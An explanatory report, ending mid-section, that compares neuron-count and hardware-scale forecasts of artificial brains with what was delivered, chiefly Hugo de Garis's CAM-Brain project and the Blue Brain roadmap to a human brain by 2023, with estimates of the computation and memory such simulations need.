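# Neuron-Count and Hardware-Scale Forecasts of Artificial Brains: What Was Promised and What Was Delivered

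## What a neuron-count forecast promises and how to score it

A neuron-count forecast predicts that someone will build or simulate a brain with a stated number of neurons by a stated year. *"CAM-Brain": ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project* (Hugo de Garis, 1996) promised an artificial brain of a billion neurons by 2001. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) reports that the project's machine could hold about 75 million.

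Other programmes have since made the same kind of promise, some for a simulated human brain and some for chips with as many connections as a human brain. Some forecasters similarly expect machine intelligence to arrive in the year when computers match the brain's processing rate. Both kinds of forecast infer a system's abilities from the size of its hardware. How far that inference holds depends on what the forecaster counts and how much a simulation leaves out.

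### Neurons, synapses and the sizes of brains

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends its own. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that runs along its output fibre, the axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Each synapse has a strength, and most neuroscientists think that changes in these strengths underlie learning. A simulation must therefore store and update the state of every neuron and synapse. In mammals, synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, so they take up most of the simulation's memory.

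The roundworm *C. elegans* has the smallest brain commonly used as a test case, with about 300 neurons. The web edition of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* puts its synapse count at about 6,200, and the report itself (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the adult fruit fly at about 140,000 neurons. A mouse brain has some 70 million neurons, a figure that Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, takes from a study of the cost of mapping one. Colombo (2016), in *Why build a virtual brain?*, uses round numbers of 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion (10¹⁴) synapses for the human brain. The synapse count is less certain than the neuron count. Modha (2012), in *10¹⁴*, cites one textbook with 60 trillion and another with 240 trillion, and Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* allows up to a quadrillion.

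Many programmes compare their models with the cortex alone, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, although most of a mammal's neurons lie elsewhere, chiefly in the cerebellum. Modha (2007) reported that Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM used 16 million neurons for a mouse-scale model of the cortex, less than a quarter of the neurons in a mouse. Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* describes a simulation of a billion neurons and 10 trillion synapses as larger than a cat's cortex. Scientific American's *IBM Simulates 4.5 percent of the Human Brain* describes the same simulation as all of the cat brain and 4.5 percent of the human one. That percentage is based on a human total of 20 billion neurons, which is a figure for the cortex. With Colombo's figure of 100 billion for the whole brain, the share falls to about one percent.

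The term "whole brain" has no fixed meaning. Zanichelli and colleagues apply it to a model with at least 90 percent of the animal's neurons, while the web edition requires 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume.

### Neuron models and what they cost

Computation is usually measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) counts the FLOP that each of eleven models needs to simulate one millisecond of one neuron's activity.

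The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs little computation. Its only variable is the voltage, which rises with input, leaks away over time and resets when it reaches the threshold. One step takes four operations and a comparison, or about 5 FLOP per millisecond. Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable for recovery after a spike and needs 13. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, tracks the opening and closing of the sodium and potassium channels that produce a real spike. Its four equations need a time step of a tenth of a millisecond, and the model takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond.

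All three are point neurons, meaning they reduce the cell to one or a few equations and ignore its shape. This saves computation but loses some of the behavior of real neurons. Izhikevich listed twenty firing patterns that real neurons show, such as bursts, delayed spikes and spikes on release from inhibition. The integrate-and-fire neuron can produce very few of them, and he called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". It is still common in very large simulations because it needs so little computation.

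His ranking has a weakness because he gave each model its own time step. Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out the step each model needs for an accurate solution. Integrate-and-fire still required the least computation, but the Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models required about the same amount as each other. Simulating rich firing patterns at 13 FLOP therefore means tolerating numerical error.

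A detailed neuron model represents the cell's shape by dividing its branches into electrical compartments. Each compartment has its own channels, and its voltage influences its neighbours. The computation needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five may be enough for many purposes, though some models use thousands. On a given machine, more detail means fewer neurons. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* describes a detailed model of the mouse cortex with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, run on one of the world's largest supercomputers. IBM had passed a billion point neurons years earlier on a much weaker machine.

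Simulations at the finer level of individual atoms can show how a channel opens, but they usually cover between a trillionth and a billionth of a second. Zanichelli and colleagues see no realistic prospect of simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time.

### The arithmetic for 10¹⁴ synapses

A hypothetical human-sized network has 10¹¹ neurons, 1,000 synapses per neuron, and an average firing rate of 10 spikes per second.

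At 16 bytes per synapse, the 10¹⁴ synapses need 1.6 petabytes of memory. Sixteen bytes is realistic, since the machines used in three successive IBM simulations had roughly 18, 16 and 11 bytes of memory per synapse. Storing only a four-byte strength for each synapse would reduce the total to 0.4 petabytes. Allowing 64 bytes, with room for variables that govern learning, would raise it to 6.4 petabytes, more than the 5.4 petabytes of memory in El Capitan, a supercomputer of the 2020s.

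Colombo calculates the minimum number of operations by multiplying the number of neurons by the firing rate and the number of synapses per neuron. Here that gives 10¹⁵ spike deliveries per second. If each delivery takes one FLOP, the synapses need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the neurons add an amount that depends on the model.

| Neuron model | FLOP per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons | FLOP/s with synapses |
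|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Izhikevich, coarse time step | 13 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 2.3 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1,200,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

Every row has the same neuron count, but the computation required varies by a factor of 80,000. The memory required also varies. If each neuron has 1,000 compartments, with four four-byte variables in each compartment, the neurons need another 1.6 petabytes, as much as all the synapses.

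The programming method matters almost as much. The sum above includes a synapse update only when a spike arrives. Many simulators instead update every synapse at every step, typically ten thousand times per simulated second, which raises the computation for synapses from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Berkeley Lab's estimate for simulating a human cortex in real time is similar, at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The range is much wider when the required level of biological detail is also undecided. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford, gives estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s.

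In 2012 IBM and Berkeley Lab simulated 1.37 × 10¹⁴ synapses with very simple neurons in 1.5 petabytes of memory, which fits the memory estimate well. But the simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time. A FLOP count leaves out the time that processors spend fetching data and passing spikes to one another. Zanichelli and colleagues identify this data movement as the main bottleneck for mammal-sized simulations. Peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth of links between chips 1.4-fold. A forecaster who extrapolates FLOP/s alone will therefore tend to predict a real-time simulation too early.

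### Five measures

Zanichelli and colleagues graded brain models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions and found that none scored highly on all ten. Those dimensions are useful for comparing models, but five measures are enough to compare promises with results: neuron count, speed, biological detail, behaviour and date.

Count is the number of model neurons and synapses that a system holds or could hold. A system can hold far fewer than it has room for. The CAM-Brain hardware had memory for 64,000 small networks, but its builders still had to produce each one.

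Speed is measured as slowdown, which is computer time divided by simulated time. A slowdown of 1 is real time, which a robot needs. At a slowdown of 1,000, one simulated second takes 1,000 seconds to run. A slowdown figure means little without the firing rate. The slowdown of Modha's 2007 rat-scale model was proportional to its average firing rate, at 9 for 1 hertz and 90 for 10 hertz.

Biological detail covers both the neuron model and the wiring, which may be random, statistical or copied from a real animal. Sandberg and Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules to quantum interactions between molecules. Most experts at their 2007 workshop expected that copying a brain would require a level somewhere between spiking networks and the chemistry inside the cell. Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished simulation, which reproduces a system's outward results, from emulation,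 which reproduces the internal causes of those results. A whole-brain emulation is faithful enough to do what a particular brain does, so matching the brain's size is necessary but not sufficient. The web edition of the 2025 survey sets minimum requirements for a whole-brain emulation: nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses, a diversity of cell types, neuron models at least as detailed as point neurons, and a time resolution fine enough for spikes.

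Researchers disagree about how much biological detail a project should include. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project, complained that IBM's model neurons were "missing 99.999% of the brain". Colombo replies that realism has no value in general and that a model needs only the features that matter for its purpose. IBM wanted to test a computer architecture, and simple neurons were adequate for that. Colombo's standard is fairer for scoring promises, as long as each model is judged by the purpose its programme announced beforehand. Modha stated plainly in 2012 that his group had not built a biologically realistic simulation of the human brain.

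Behaviour is what the system does when it receives input, such as recognising a digit, steering a body or learning a task. A neuron count does not determine it. Colombo contrasts an IBM simulation of 65 billion neurons, which yielded information about the computer that ran it, with Spaun, a model of 2.5 million neurons by Chris Eliasmith and colleagues. Spaun could perceive, move, learn from reward and reason because its designers began with a theory of how those abilities fit together. Sandberg and Bostrom's scale of success also helps to score behaviour. It runs from activity that looks brain-like, such as a sleep rhythm, through the full behaviour of a species, to the memories and skills of one individual.

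The date criterion compares the year a system did what the forecast promised with the year the forecast gave. If a system reaches the promised neuron count on time but produces the promised behaviour ten years later, it has a separate date for each.

In this invented example, a laboratory meets its neuron-count forecast but misses on speed, detail, behaviour and date. It promises that by 2010 it will build a mouse brain of 70 million neurons, wired like a real mouse's, that runs in real time and guides a robot through a maze. In 2013 it switches on 70 million integrate-and-fire neurons with 1,000 random connections each. The network fits in about 1.1 terabytes and needs 200 seconds for each simulated second. It has no eyes, motors or task, so it produces only irregular spikes. The laboratory can still truthfully announce a simulation with as many neurons as a mouse.

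### Three kinds of promise

A funded milestone is a target that a sponsor pays a team to reach. The American defence research agency DARPA wanted its SyNAPSE programme to lead to a machine with 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, and ATR, de Garis's employer in Kyoto, ran an eight-year project that aimed for a billion neurons. Such targets should be judged most strictly, by the terms and date that the sponsor accepted. This also protects the team, because a programme that delivers the synapses it promised has not failed just because its machine doesn't think.

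Public statements of vision make larger claims than contract milestones and are less binding. De Garis and Korkin wrote in 2001 that a robot kitten should be running around the laboratory under the control of its artificial brain in about two years, and that brain-based computing might create a trillion-dollar market within ten. No contract depended on the market prediction. Such statements belong in the record because they shape what funders and the public expect, but a missed vision is stronger evidence about its author's judgement than about the engineering. Visions and milestones can be hard to tell apart. Modha's 2012 announcement describes the 10¹⁴ synapses as both DARPA's "ultimate vision" and its metric.

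Outside forecasts come from people who are not building the machine. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the memory and processing needed to emulate a brain at each level of detail, then extended hardware trends to find the earliest year in which a given budget could buy that much. The result assumes that the trend continues, that the chosen level of detail is sufficient, and that someone also manages to scan a brain and interpret the scan. If the hardware arrives on schedule but no emulation follows, the hardware forecast was still correct, but a forecaster who treated hardware as the only obstacle was wrong.

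## ATR's CAM-Brain: a billion neurons by 2001

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist, started the CAM-Brain Project at ATR's Kyoto laboratory in 1993. For his doctorate he had evolved small neural networks to control Lizzy, a simulated four-legged creature. Separate networks made Lizzy walk straight, turn left, mate or peck at food. De Garis recalled in 1996 that nearly every network he tried to evolve had worked, but each one he added slowed the simulation on his Macintosh. He wanted a robot kitten with about a thousand behaviours, far more than a personal computer could run. He therefore planned to grow the networks in computer memory and evolve them on special hardware.

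### Growing and evolving a circuit

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a limited number of states. All the cells update together at each tick of a clock, following rules that determine each cell's new state only from its current state and those of its neighbours. A cellular automata machine, or CAM, is a computer built to apply such rules quickly. De Garis wrote rules that made trails of cells behave like nerve fibres.

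In his first model, growth began with a short trail three cells wide. A sequence of growth signals travelled down the middle, and each one made the trail extend, turn or split when it reached the end. Some trails served as axons and others as dendrites, the branches that carry incoming signals to a neuron. A synapse formed where an axon met a dendrite. Once growth had finished, the same trails carried neural signals. A signal kept its full strength along the axon, then weakened steadily along the dendrite, so the distance from synapse to neuron determined the weight of the connection.

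De Garis wrote the rules by hand and used a genetic algorithm to find the sequence of growth signals, which he called the chromosome. The algorithm starts with a population of random chromosomes and grows a circuit from each. It feeds signals into every circuit and scores the output against the designer's target. It discards the low scorers, copies the high scorers with random changes, and repeats the cycle for up to several hundred generations. The best circuit becomes a module. People decide which modules the brain needs, what each should do and how to connect them.

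De Garis thought the method's great strength was that the designer never has to understand how a module works. The designer still has to know what the module should produce.

By April 1996 de Garis had written about 11,000 rules for a two-dimensional version of the model and more than 160,000 for a three-dimensional one. In the two-dimensional version he had evolved a constant output, an oscillator, circuits with many synapses, and a simple retina of 16 neurons that measured the velocity of a moving line. Evolving the oscillator took a day on a workstation.

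### The case for 2001

An early summary of the project, CAFAQ's *A 50,000 Neuron Artificial Brain*, calls a billion neurons "quite feasible because RAM is cheap" and identifies the processor as the bottleneck. The best processor available, MIT's CAM-8, updated 200 million cells a second.

De Garis calculated that a CAM-8 could evolve a four-neuron circuit in 50 seconds. Assuming that the time would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, he estimated that ten machines would need five months to evolve a million neurons. He then assumed that electronics would double in both speed and density every two years. Over eight years, each would increase 16-fold, so a "CAM-2001" would update about 51 billion cells a second. Ten such machines would evolve a billion neurons in 19 months, and a hundred would take two months.

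He also hoped for nanoscale electronics, which he thought a billion neurons would probably require. He cited a 1990 estimate by Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of MIT that a machine able to update a trillion cells every 100 picoseconds would be feasible within ten years.

The calculation has three weaknesses. First, 2001 was only five years away when de Garis published it, and even six years of doubling would have multiplied speed and density by only 8 each, stretching the 19 months to more than six years. Second, his memory estimate was too low. He expected to fit 40 neurons into a million three-dimensional cells, so a billion neurons would need 25 trillion cells, or 25 terabytes at his figure of one byte per cell, far more than the gigabytes of cheap memory he had in mind. Third, he used a population of 10 and 100 generations for every size of network, which assumes that a useful brain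 needs no more search per neuron than a four-neuron circuit. He did warn that his times were lower bounds and excluded human thinking time.

### A moving schedule

ATR signed a contract for a purpose-built CAM-Brain Machine on Christmas Eve 1996. The hardware designer was Michael Korkin, who founded Genobyte in Colorado. According to *"CAM-Brain Machine (CBM)" Contract Signed!*, a project update forwarded by Leitl (1997), Korkin was to deliver a prototype by April 1997 and the full machine by the end of that year. In a 1997 talk, *ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*, de Garis promised the kitten and a design for a 10,000-module brain by the same date.

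The dates then slipped. Broderick (1997), in *the latest on de Garis's CAM brains*, copied a new schedule from de Garis's homepage that December. Bashor (1999), in *Robot To Demonstrate Evolvable Neural Network Hardware*, reported another schedule after de Garis visited Berkeley Lab. De Garis, in *ATR's Artificial Brain Project*, gave a target of up to 32,000 modules for 1999. De Garis and Korkin set the last of these dates after the machine was running.

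| Date of statement | Machine ready | Kitten ready | Brain design ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | End of 1997 | End of 1997 | 10,000 modules by end of 1997 |
| December 1997 | Summer 1998 | April 1999 | 10,000 modules by end of 1998 |
| Early 1999 | First quarter of 1999 | Within a couple of years | Up to 32,000 modules in 1999 |
| About 2000 | In use since December 1999 | In about two years | 64,000 modules in about two years |

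De Garis also planned, on the December 1997 homepage, to grow the brain and its staff tenfold every two years. He wanted 100,000 modules and 20 engineers in 1999–2000, a million modules and 200 engineers in 2001–2002, and ten million modules and 2,000 engineers in 2003–2005. This plan conflicted with his forecast of a billion neurons by 2001, which he repeated on the same page. His modules then had roughly 100 neurons each, so the plan would have produced 100 million neurons in 2001–2002 and a billion in 2003–2005.

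According to the homepage, the group already had 10 million neurons. Broderick (1996), in *de Garis brain project*, had copied that figure thirteen months earlier. De Garis can hardly have evolved them all. They would have made up about 100,000 modules. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, wrote that evolving one module on the CAM-8 took up to 69 minutes. At that rate, the full set would have taken about 13 years. Filling memory with neurons was far easier. In 1995 de Garis and his colleague Felix Gers had laid out 25,000 from a single "seeder" cell, which spread through the grid and left copies of a standard neuron behind.

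### What the machine could hold

The original model had too many rules to build into chips, so the group replaced it with a much simpler one called CoDi, short for "collect and distribute". Each neuron occupies one cell, and trails are one cell wide. Each signal is one bit, compared with eight in the old model. A neuron adds or subtracts one from a small counter for each incoming signal and fires when the count passes a threshold. A module is a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, with a chromosome of about 91,000 bits that determines where the neurons go and how their trails grow.

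Korkin's team implemented this model in 72 reprogrammable chips. In one mode, the machine ran the genetic algorithm to evolve a module. In the other, it ran a whole brain by loading the stored modules into the chips one after another and passing signals between them.

In December 1998, de Garis and colleagues gave the design capacity as 32,768 modules and 37.7 million neurons. They acknowledged the original goal of a billion neurons and called it "still reachable if we really want". In *CoDi Technique*, Buller, Chodakowski and colleagues (1999) gave the final figures as 64,640 modules, 74,465,280 neurons and 131 billion cell updates a second.

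The processor forecast had therefore come true early. The machine was two and a half times as fast as de Garis's hypothetical CAM-2001, but about 76 billion times slower than the machine Margolus and Toffoli had thought feasible. Evolving a module could take 829 billion cell updates, which the new machine could perform in about six seconds.

The neuron count of 74 million fell short of a billion by a factor of 13, and even that count overstates the result. CoDi allows one neuron for every 12 cells, whereas the 1996 estimate assumed one for every 25,000. At the earlier density, the machine's 893 million cells would have held about 36,000 neurons. The 74 million also counts places where a neuron could go, not actual neurons. Each module has 1,152 such places, and its chromosome determines which are filled. De Garis and colleagues describe a typical module as having several hundred neurons.

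A full brain would also have been slow by the group's own standard. De Garis and colleagues wrote that controlling a robot takes 50 to 100 update cycles per module, 10 to 20 times a second, which comes to at least 500 cycles a second. With all 64,640 modules in use, the machine ran about 147 cycles a second. To reach 500, it could use at most 19,000 modules, or 22 million neurons. A billion CoDi neurons, a number still claimed to be reachable, would have fit in about 16 gigabytes of memory, but the machine would have updated them only 11 times a second.

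No one filled the available space with working circuits either. The modules described in these papers came from software simulations, and each did one small job. One computed exclusive-or, a logic function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Others acted as timers, told two square waves apart, or responded more strongly to a moving line than to random dots. Buller and colleagues evolved a one-bit memory that passed all 32 of its tests. These results show that the genetic algorithm could find useful small circuits, but they give little evidence of whether thousands of such circuits would work together. De Garis and Korkin still described systems of even ten modules as a future step. According to the trade article *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself*, the 2001 Guinness book nevertheless listed the machine as the "World's Most Complex Artificial Brain" because of its 74.5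 million neurons.

### The kitten

Robokoneko, Japanese for "robot kitten", was to have 23 motors, a camera and a radio link to the machine. De Garis and colleagues said they had chosen a kitten to attract media attention and funding. De Garis told Bashor he would count the project a success if the kitten could amuse an average person for half an hour. According to Bioprocess Online (1999), the developers admitted they could not predict how the brain would perform once connected to the robot.

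The kitten appears to have existed only in simulation. Evolving movements on a physical robot would have been too slow, so the group used commercial software that modelled its mechanics. De Garis and Korkin illustrated their account with a mechanical design. *Genobyte's Brain thinks for itself* describes Korkin using his laptop to show a virtual cat that walked, jumped and pranced after several thousand generations of evolution.

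Even the virtual cat may not have had a neural network controlling it. The article attributes the cat's movements to the machine's network, but Korkin explained that his team treated the sequence of motor actions itself as the chromosome. That matches a preliminary step de Garis and Korkin described, in which software first evolved the movements and the machine was then supposed to evolve modules that reproduced them.

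### Starlab's bankruptcy as an explanation

In February 2000, de Garis moved to Starlab, a Brussels laboratory that bought a CAM-Brain Machine for $500,000. De Garis had written in a 1997 message, forwarded by Leitl (1997) in *Maximizing Evolution Speed & CAM-Brain Machine*, that he expected further machines to cost about $70,000 each.

*The exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis* (Broderick, 2002) reproduced de Garis's account of what followed. Starlab's first building had poor air-conditioning, and switching on the machine often cut the power. The machine worked properly after a move to a larger building, but Starlab did not pay the hardware contractor in full, and the contractor switched the machine off over the internet. Starlab then went bankrupt in mid-2001. De Garis had seen the machine run for about a month. Four machines existed. The contractor had one, and de Garis supposed that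 the other three, one in Japan and two in Europe, were gathering dust. He believed that without these troubles an artificial brain could have arrived in 2001 or 2002.

The group had settled for a maximum of 40 million neurons by December 1998, so the bankruptcy cannot explain why it fell short of a billion. The bankruptcy better explains why nobody learned what the machine could do. By de Garis's account, the hardware met its specification and evolved modules in a few seconds. With a few more years of funding, his group might have connected tens or even hundreds of modules.

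At six seconds each, the machine could evolve all 64,000 modules in under five days, but the group did not have 64,000 specifications to give it. De Garis and Korkin allowed half an hour of thought for each specification and estimated that 16 people would need two years to write them all. At the same rate, specifying a billion neurons would take more than 430 person-years. With enough money, the group could have hired people to do this work, if half an hour was a realistic allowance.

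It probably was not, because the designer needs a target output for every module. The simulated kitten could supply one for a leg movement. But de Garis and colleagues expected most modules to handle perception and decisions, and for those a designer must first work out what signals the parts of a brain should send one another. They called this architecture the project's biggest challenge and made it their main task for 1999. A year later they still had not done it. The profile *Hugo de Garis* quotes him as saying, "We still haven't a clue how the brain works".

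De Garis and colleagues suspected that single-bit signals had made the modules harder to evolve. An evolved module could follow an arbitrary target curve for only a limited time, so a long movement would need several modules working in turn. Better hardware might have eased this problem, but Xilinx had stopped making the chip family the machine depended on.

By the summer of 2002 de Garis was an associate professor in Utah and was looking for money to build a second-generation machine. He and his assistants had learned to program the chips themselves so no contractor could shut them out again. Broderick also quotes him on a new line of work, quantum algorithms that he said would measure the fitness of every possible chromosome at once. A quantum computer can hold all the chromosomes in superposition, but a measurement returns only one. Even with a perfect search, someone would have had to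 specify what each module should do.

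## Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project: a human brain by 2023

De Garis needed someone to decide what each module of his artificial brain should do. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), hoped to avoid that work by copying real brain tissue, whose parts already work together. In June 2005 EPFL and IBM agreed to start the Blue Brain Project, which would rebuild a piece of rat brain in a supercomputer from measurements of its cells. Markram later founded the Human Brain Project, a European programme intended to extend the same method to the human brain.

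### The roadmap

Markram's (2012) Scientific American article includes a chart titled "More Computer = More Brain", which places five models along a line of rising computer speed and memory: a single neuron in 2005, a column of rat cortex with 10,000 neurons in 2008, a "mesocircuit" of 100 columns in 2011, a complete rodent brain of 100 mesocircuits in 2014, and a complete human brain, 1,000 times larger than the rodent's, in 2023.

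Markram tied each model to a generation of computers. The column had run on a machine rated in teraflops (10¹² FLOP/s). He wrote that petaflops (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) were enough to model a rat brain of 200 million neurons cell by cell, and that a human brain of 89 billion neurons would need an exaflop machine (10¹⁸ FLOP/s), which he expected around 2020. He added that even that machine could not simulate a human brain molecule by molecule.

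Markram was more cautious at the start. In May 2006 he told an audience in Boston that the project was "probably going to outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*. Three years later, in his TEDGlobal talk in Oxford, *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, he said of building a brain, "We can do it within 10 years", and promised that if the project succeeded, it would send TED a hologram to talk to the audience.

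Between those two statements, the project finished one model of one column, which Markram called a proof of concept. The column had about one nine-millionth of the neurons in a human brain. Markram also wrote in the 2012 article that scientists could be running the first simulations of the human brain by the end of the decade, and the article's chart put the complete brain in 2023.

### How the reconstruction works

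A column is a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre across and one and a half millimetres high. Markram compared it to a processor that evolution had copied until the skull was full, which is why his roadmap could measure a brain's size in columns. But in 2008 neuroscientists were still debating how large a functional column is and where to find one, according to the Blue Brain Project's own year-by-year record, *Timeline and Achievements*.

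Markram (2006) explained that he began with the part of the cortex that handles touch in two-week-old rats because neurons are easy to see in slices of such young tissue, and his laboratory had spent ten years recording from thousands of them. Mouse neurons were too small for the recordings he needed from their branches. The cat's visual cortex was better mapped, but researchers lacked data on its synapses and ion channels.

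The work starts with patch clamping, in which a researcher places the tip of a glass pipette against a neuron's membrane and measures the voltage across it. By recording from several neurons at once, the researcher can also learn which of them connect and how strongly. The team traces each cell's shape in three dimensions and repairs the branches that slicing cut off. Software then makes many varied copies of the cell, adds ion channels, and adjusts the channels until each copy responds to an electric current as the real cell did.

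Next the software fills the column with cells, distributing the types among the cortex's six layers in the proportions found in real tissue, with roughly 2,000 neurons in most layers. About a quarter are interneurons, cells of more than 30 types that mostly inhibit their neighbours. The branches of neighbouring cells pass close to one another at millions of points, and a synapse can form at any of them. The software selects among these points to match measurements of how often one type of cell contacts another, with how many synapses, and on which branches. Finally the researchers run the circuit, compare it with experiments on living tissue, and correct the rules where the results differ.

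Markram wanted detailed neurons because there are always many ways to engineer a function. A network of point neurons can produce the right output through a mechanism that no brain uses. He argued that a model built from measured parts is less likely to do this.

A human brain also has far more parts to measure, and the method depends on predicting most of them. Markram agreed with his critics that nobody can measure all 100 trillion connections in a human brain, so he proposed finding the rules by which brains grow and having a computer apply them. The best evidence for this approach came from the column. In 2012 the team compared a virtual circuit with a sample of real tissue and derived rules that predict where synapses form.

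Those rules turned out simpler than Markram had expected. In his TED talk he had said that neurons "choose very carefully who they connect with". By 2020 he thought that most connections were statistical accidents that happen where neurons' branches meet, as he told Mackenzie in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*. If he is right, a modest set of statistics can replace billions of individual measurements.

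The Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* says that the project's models hold average information about neurons and their connections and are "not exact digital twins of a specific brain". Even a full-sized model of this kind would therefore fall short of a whole-brain emulation. If an animal's memories depend on the strengths of particular synapses, a model built from averages would not contain those memories.

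Another problem, which Haueis and Slaby identified in *Brain in the Shell*, is that a model's predictions are only as good as the biological data that constrain it. They found a consensus among neuroscientists in 2015 that most of the data for a model running from molecules to the whole brain did not yet exist.

### The column and the million-cell circuit

The project announced its column several times. It built a version with simplified neurons in the summer of 2006 and declared an initial model complete in November 2007. Lehrer concluded in *Out of the Blue* (2008) that the sceptics had mostly been proved wrong. One of them, Terry Sejnowski of the Salk Institute, had called the project "bound to fail". In 2008 the team gave the column a simulated electrical pulse. Markram said that spikes spread between the layers and oscillated as they do in living slices, although nobody had programmed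 that behaviour.

Lehrer declared the sceptics wrong in 2008, seven years before the column was published and they could examine it. In the project's timeline, the column shown at a conference in 2012 is a "first reconstruction", the validated version dates from 2014, and the version published in 2015 is a "first draft".

That 2015 paper, in the journal *Cell*, was the project's first major result. According to Scientific American's *Supercomputer Simulates Rat Brain Fragment*, more than 80 researchers worked on the model, which had about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a piece of tissue the size of a grain of sand. Markram said that simulated whisker movements produced the same results in the model as in real experiments. The model left out blood vessels, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and plasticity, the changes in synapses that underlie learning, so it could not learn. It also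 had no body or task.

Chris Eliasmith, whose much simpler Spaun model could already carry out tasks, objected that the complexity of Markram's model "far outstrips the simplicity of what is being captured". He considered it inefficient, since thousands of extra variables do not help explain neural activity if a few equations per neuron can reproduce it. Markram called his model an imperfect draft that further experiments would improve.

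The project's own record does not support the claim, made in some accounts, that the project also reached the next step on the roadmap, a circuit of 100 columns and a million cells, by July 2011. For 2011 the timeline lists new staff, a new office, and papers on modelling cells and on virtual tissue, but no circuit of that size. In the 2012 article Markram still called going beyond the column to a brain region the "next step". When he listed the project's milestones for Mackenzie in 2020, he went from the single microcircuit to a region of around 2 million neurons, and the paper on that region was still in preparation.

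In 2011 the team may have loaded a hundred copies of the column into a computer to test the computer's capacity. That would have matched the promised neuron count, but it would not have reconstructed a larger brain area from that area's own data.

| Roadmap year | Promised model | Neurons promised | Largest detailed model on record by then | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Column | 10,000 | 10,000, announced in 2007 | None |
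| 2011 | 100 columns | 1 million | 10,000 | 100-fold |
| 2014 | Rodent brain | 100 million | 31,000, published in 2015 | 3,200-fold |
| 2023 | Human brain | 100 billion | Just over 4 million | 25,000-fold |

### From a column to a cortex

In 2019 the project extended its wiring rules to the whole mouse neocortex. The team combined two large datasets, derived rules for which neurons connect with which, and used them to generate a possible wiring for 10 million neurons with 88 billion synapses. Markram told Mackenzie that the available data were "very sparse". A later simulation could use this map of connections, but the 10 million neurons in it were not themselves simulated.

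In September 2023, the project released its largest detailed model, a reconstruction of much of the touch area in the young rat's cortex. It has over 4 million neurons and more than 14 billion connections. Each neuron has about 3,500 connections, compared with 1,200 in the 2015 model, partly because a larger block of tissue contains more of the cells that send signals to any one neuron. The model passed the million-cell target about 12 years late. The roadmap had called for a complete human brain by 2023, but the model has roughly one neuron for every 22,000 in a human brain and one connection for every 7,000.

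The models grew from 31,000 neurons in 2015 to 4 million in 2023, a 130-fold increase, or a doubling about every 14 months. At that pace, a model would reach 89 billion neurons around 2040. But both models cover the same part of the rat's cortex, where the data are best, and every other region needs its own measurements.

Blue Brain ended in December 2024. In 2020 Markram still expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028. For its final year, the project defined "mission accomplished" as overcoming most of the obstacles to semi-automatically building models of mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. It planned to deliver a reference model of the whole mouse brain, with detailed neurons in most parts and simplified models for the less-studied areas. When it closed, the project announced that it had completed its mission by developing all the main algorithms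 for building faithful digital copies of the brain.

Neither statement reports results from a simulation of a complete mouse brain. If the reference model counts as the rodent brain on the roadmap, it came ten years late and in less detail than Markram had planned. It is clearer that the project delivered algorithms and data. The project left about 300 papers, 18 million lines of code and a public platform that other laboratories can use, and a new foundation took over its support in 2025.

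### Whether the computers were too slow

Markram's chart implies that each model could be built once a powerful enough computer existed. His forecast of the computers was good. In May 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass an exaflop in the public ranking of supercomputers. That was two years later than he had expected, but a year before his date for the human brain. Frontier drew about 21 megawatts, close to the 20 he had predicted.

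One exaflop is far too little to simulate a human brain in real time if every neuron is detailed. Markram told Scientific American in 2015 that the rat model ran a billion calculations every 25 microseconds. If that is the model's time step, each neuron needs about 1.3 million operations per simulated millisecond, close to the 1.2 million estimated earlier for a neuron with 1,000 compartments. At that rate, simulating 89 billion neurons in real time would take about 115 exaflops. Markram's own estimate was far higher. He said that a human simulation would need a billion times as many calculations as the rat model, which would come to 40,000 exaflops, although a human brain has only about 3 million times as many neurons as the model.

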